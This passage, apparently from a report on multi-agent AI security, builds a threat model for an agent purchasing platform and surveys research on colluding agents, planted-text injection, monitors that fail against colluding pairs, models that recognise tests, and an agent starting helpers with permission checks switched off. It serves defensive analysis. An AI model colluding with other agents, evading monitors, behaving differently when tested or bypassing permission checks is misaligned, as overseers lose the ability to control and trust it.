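This shortcut is riskier than using authority. OpenAI's agents turned a software package repository into a message board, so the official list of channels may be incomplete. Sellers can also match one another's prices without exchanging messages, so the operator shouldn't remove a set of sellers from the price-fixing list just because they have no private channel.

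For some harms, the list of dangerous coalitions is still long. If any ten of the twenty agents could force through a bad decision, the list has 184,756 coalitions of ten. The operator should then write down the rule "any ten" instead of listing them, and use a limit on the number of faulty agents, as the Byzantine model does.

### What could bring each set together

Suppose an attacker has a 2 percent chance each year of taking over P and a 2 percent chance of taking over A. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.04 percent. But P and A run on the same company's servers. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a break-in there that captures both, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.04 percent, 26 times as high.

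The operator would have to guess these figures, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact values. Even if a break-in at the hosting company were ten times less likely, P and A would still be 3.5 times as likely to fail together as on separate servers.

A false payment also needs a willing seller. If each of the three selling firms has a 10 percent chance of being willing to join the fraud, the chance that at least one is willing is 27 percent, and the yearly risk falls from 1.04 to about 0.28 percent. An attacker who can register its own firm doesn't have to wait for a dishonest seller, so the risk returns to about 1.04 percent. Checks on new members are therefore part of the defence against payment fraud.

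Multiplying probabilities in this way would be a mistake for price-fixing, because the sellers watch one another and respond to the same market. It is more useful to check whether the conditions for a cartel hold, such as whether a seller would quickly notice a rival's secret discount.

The completed threat model looks like this:

| Dangerous coalition | What could bring it together | Controls | Events that require a review |
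|---|---|---|---|
| P, A and any one seller | A break-in at the hosting company, or planted text that fools both P and A | Move A to other servers, keep it on a different model from P, use separate staff and passwords | P or A changes its model, servers, owner or authority; a new seller joins |
| S1, S2 and S3 | A pact, price-matching on a public board, or one contractor running all three agents | Sealed bids, delayed publication of prices, more sellers | A seller joins, leaves or merges; the price rules change; sellers start sharing a contractor |

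A control for one harm can affect another harm. If a fourth seller with enough stock joins, a cartel needs four members instead of three, but {S4, P, A} becomes a fourth way to make a false payment. Keeping P and A apart also blocks this fourth way.

The operator won't hear about every change. For example, a developer may update Model 1 without telling the firms that use it, so the operator also needs to review the threat model on a regular schedule.

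### Where an attacker starts and who counts as a member

The four starting positions for an attacker in the survey by Yang and colleagues, subtitled *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, look like this on the platform:

| Attacker's position | Example |
|---|---|
| Outside the system | Somebody hides an instruction in a web page that B1 reads |
| An ordinary user | An employee of B1's company gives B1 a misleading order |
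| A member | A firm uses S1 to send false invoices |
| In control of shared machinery | Somebody gets into the hosting company's servers |

An attacker's position affects how many members of a dangerous coalition they can reach at once. Access to the hosting company's servers could give them both P and A. An outsider might also reach both by planting text in an invoice, since both read invoices, but the same text would have to fool two different models.

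Yang and colleagues also treat membership as part of a system's security state, because many guarantees hold only if no more than a certain fraction of members are malicious. Suppose an attacker controls two of the platform's seven agents, which is within the Byzantine limit. If the attacker registers three more, it controls five of ten agents, which exceeds the limit of three, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the attacker hasn't hijacked any other agent.

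Departures also matter because an agent that leaves may have passed on a password or started another agent that still has its permissions. Yang and colleagues distinguish containment from recovery, since stopping an attacker from spreading further doesn't undo what it has already changed.

### Removing a relation to find the cause

A failure in a group of agents isn't necessarily caused by their interaction. To check, Yang and colleagues recommend removing the relation between the agents, such as a message channel or a shared memory, and rerunning the test.

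| Result without the relation | What interaction contributed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Much the same failure | Little or nothing | B1 obeys an instruction in a catalogue whether or not other agents are present |
| A weaker or rarer failure | It made an existing problem worse | A lone agent completed 10 of 100 harmful browsing tasks, and a team with four specialists completed 31 |
| No failure | It created the problem | Separate harmless answers from B1, B2 and P reveal S1's next bid |

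Price-fixing doesn't fit this table, because a lone seller can't form a cartel. In such cases, the test has to keep the group and change one relation within it. But a single change can mislead. Anthropic's selling agents kept matching one another's prices after they lost their private channels, because they could still see a public board. A tester who removed only the private channels might have concluded that communication didn't matter.

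*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) uses a similar method to test whether live conversation matters. An agent first answers a two-option question correctly on its own. It then interacts with another agent, and the researchers record whether it switches to the wrong answer. For comparison, they show agents fixed text and replayed messages. If a replay misleads an agent as often as a live partner does, the text alone can explain the failure. The main panel had 13 models from six developers.

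### What the survey's audit found

Yang and colleagues examined 44 works whose main contribution was to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Twenty-one studied attacks that could also work on a lone agent, but only six compared the group with a lone agent. Thirty-six studied something with no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of those included a comparison focused on a relation within the group. Some works fall into both categories.

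The other works may still describe real attacks, but without the comparison, a reader can't tell whether to repair the agents or change how they interact.

The set of agents stayed fixed in 42 of the 44 works. The other two let agents start new agents to a limited extent, under a single administrator. So none of the 44 tested what the platform faces when an unknown company's agent joins and later leaves.

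The scores are also hard to compare. Thirteen works calculated an "attack success rate", but they counted different events. One test might count every message that fools an agent, while another counts only runs that end in harm. Twenty works examined complete records of what the agents did, but only one reported an explicit map of how each event depended on earlier ones. An investigator needs such a map to trace responsibility, and Yang and colleagues recommend checking it by replaying the run with one step changed.

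### Testing the whole platform

The Gradient Institute recommends assembling all the agents in a controlled copy of the real system and letting them interact over many rounds, because group failures often take time to develop. This is harder than testing agents separately. On the platform, six other firms would have to lend their agents, or the operator would have to build stand-ins that might behave differently from the real ones.

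*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes changing which agents take part and deliberately introducing faults. Testers then record whether the system detects each fault, contains it, passes it on or recovers. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt give delayed and corrupted messages as examples. The operator could make P release one payment without a receipt and see whether A stops it, then repeat the test after replacing A's model.

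*Colosseum* measures collusion by regret, the gap between the best result a team could have achieved and the one it did achieve. Its agents divide up software tasks for a shared project, so researchers can calculate the best assignment. The platform's sellers have no such shared goal, so the operator could instead compare their prices with the prices they set in a run where they can't see one another's.

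Testers need many runs to detect rare failures. In the attempt to reproduce part of the Hugging Face incident, an agent posted a solution for others in about one run in 300. At that rate, a tester who did 100 runs would have a 72 percent chance of seeing no such case, and would need about 900 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

### Controls and the links they break

| Control | Link it breaks | Main cost |
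|---|---|---|
| Diverse models | One weakness that affects several agents | More models to check, and more chances for one to fail |
| Limited authority | An agent's ability to complete a harmful action | Delays and too many requests for approval |
| Oversight of groups | Harm divided into innocent-looking parts | Computing power, privacy and a tempting target for attackers |
| Open channels | Private coordination | Rivals can see one another's prices, and bad ideas can spread |
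| Complaints that someone reads | Silence about a known problem | Staff time and false accusations |

#### Diverse models

The main argument for using different models is that ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones. Suppose planted text has a 10 percent chance of fooling any given model. If P and A used the same model, the text would fool both 10 percent of the time. If they used two models that fail independently, it would fool both only 1 percent of the time, but it would fool at least one 19 percent of the time.

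That is a good exchange for false payments, which need both agents, but it would be a bad one for a secret that either agent could leak alone. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt add that attackers can exploit the differences between models, for instance by giving one part of a harmful job to a carefully trained model and the rest to a model with its safeguards removed.

#### Limited authority

If A must approve every payment, P can't complete a false one alone. But Hagag and colleagues found that narrow roles aren't always safer. In one design they tested, a coordinator handed out a single action at a time and checked the result before giving the next. This team completed 3 percent of the harmful browsing tasks, compared with 10 percent for a lone agent. But it completed 25 percent of the harmful coding tasks, compared with 9.4 percent for the lone agent. It also completed more of the harmless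 coding tasks, 70 percent instead of 58, so a company that looked only at useful work might have chosen it. Hagag and colleagues conclude that no design is safest everywhere.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that a five-agent workflow can turn one operation into five requests for human approval, and that people who receive too many may approve them without looking. Some systems also approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker can send one on a Friday evening, when it is likely to go unanswered. Refusing unanswered requests would prevent this but delay some legitimate payments until Monday.

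#### Oversight of groups

In the ORBIT coding test, monitors that sharply reduced attacks by one agent had no measurable effect on a colluding pair. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that monitoring each agent separately also fails when someone splits a harmful task among several agents.

The list of dangerous coalitions makes group oversight more manageable because the operator doesn't need to study all 127 sets. It needs someone to compare each invoice with P's payment and A's approval, and to compare the three sellers' prices with one another. A can do the price check, but any coalition that includes A also needs a monitor from the operator's own staff or a second audit firm.

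OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all of the model's outside work that involves tools. A monitor that sees everything also holds every firm's secrets, which makes it worth attacking. Anderson warns against training agents to satisfy a monitor if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, because the agents may learn to hide that behaviour better.

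#### Open channels

Promptfoo's *Covert Agent Collusion*, a summary of *Colosseum*'s results, describes models that began to favour their own coalition over the team once some of them had a private channel, even though nobody had told them to collude. The models included GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not apply to newer ones, but it supports making conversations visible to others.

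Openness can also help colluders. The public board in Anthropic's market let sellers match prices, and false proofs spread through Google DeepMind's shared library. The platform should therefore make messages about deliveries and payments visible to everyone involved, but hide rival bids until bidding closes.

A filter that rewrites messages to remove secret signals can also remove details that the receiving agent needs, according to Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt. If it removes "excluding tax" from a quote, for instance, B1 may choose the wrong seller.

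#### Complaints that someone reads

As Clark notes, nobody was actively monitoring the complaints tool that DeepMind's agents used, and Vaid tested only agents' warnings to one another. Neither experiment shows what happens when a person reads a complaint and acts on it, so the case for this control is plausible but unproven.

Reviewing complaints would also require staff, since two hundred a week at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours. Some complaints would come from sellers trying to get a competitor banned. The operator could start with complaints that name a specific payment and freeze that payment while somebody checks the receipt. This would limit the loss from a real fraud without removing a seller just because a rival complained.

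### What developers test before release

Developers' system cards describe the tests a model went through before release. In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of multi-agent test in them: some basic capability tests of Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena. Two system cards from September added to this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests of agent teams on 166 tasks of rebuilding a program from its compiled version and documentation. Five equal agents reached a score of 0.6 in half the time a lone agent needed, but used more computation. The tests measured score, speed and cost, and the card lists no separate safety test for groups. Monitoring of actual use found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started helper agents with permission checks switched off. On the purchasing platform, such a helper would have authority that the operator's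 inventory doesn't show.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes safety tests of unwanted communication between agents. One test used difficult tasks similar to those in the Hugging Face incident. Speculation about other agents and possible contact appeared in 43 percent of sampled runs for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and under 4 percent for Astra. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent. Another test gave the agent a browsing task and a simulated message board that encouraged improper actions, such as disclosing private information.

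| Behaviour on the message board | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed its improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

This is a large improvement on a test that OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour. But OpenAI wrote the board's messages in advance, so the test measures how one agent responds to fixed text. It can't show what happens when several agents reply to one another, recruit others or change their plans. OpenAI says none of its measures covers communication between agents working for the same user in its coding tool, although it noticed such communication in internal testing.

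Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave differently on a real platform, so as models get better at recognising tests, low failure rates become weaker evidence that they will behave well in real use.

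Testing may be sparse partly because it is difficult. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as particularly difficult when several agents are involved. A developer also can't know which other companies' agents its model will meet. Because the platform's operator does know, some of this testing is the operator's responsibility, however thorough the system cards become.

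### When one attacker is enough

The extra detail is useful only if it would change a control. Suppose B1's company uses three agents to read public price lists and write a memo for a manager. The agents have the same principal and can't place orders, but any one of them could put a false price in the memo. No attack needs more than one agent, so the company can assume a single attacker, protect each agent and have the manager check the prices.

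A two-sided model is also enough when a guarantee already covers any coalition that could plausibly form. If the operator is confident that no more than two of its seven agents will ever be faulty at once, a Byzantine protocol can protect the joint record of deliveries without anyone having to predict which agents will side with each other. The operator still needs the list of coalitions for payments and prices.

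A group with one principal can still be unsafe, though. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies agents that a single organisation controls and finds that they still pose distinctive risks. The browsing teams that completed more harmful tasks than a lone agent also had only one user. In such cases, assuming one attacker is reasonable as long as the tests cover the whole team.

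*Pandora's Toolbox* supports this approach by showing that a system of agents is itself a bigger agent. Its proof treats the system as closed, so the system has to include any outside agent whose messages matter. Including all of them is easy for three agents writing a memo and much harder for an open marketplace. B1's company should start listing coalitions if it later lets the three agents negotiate with sellers and place orders.
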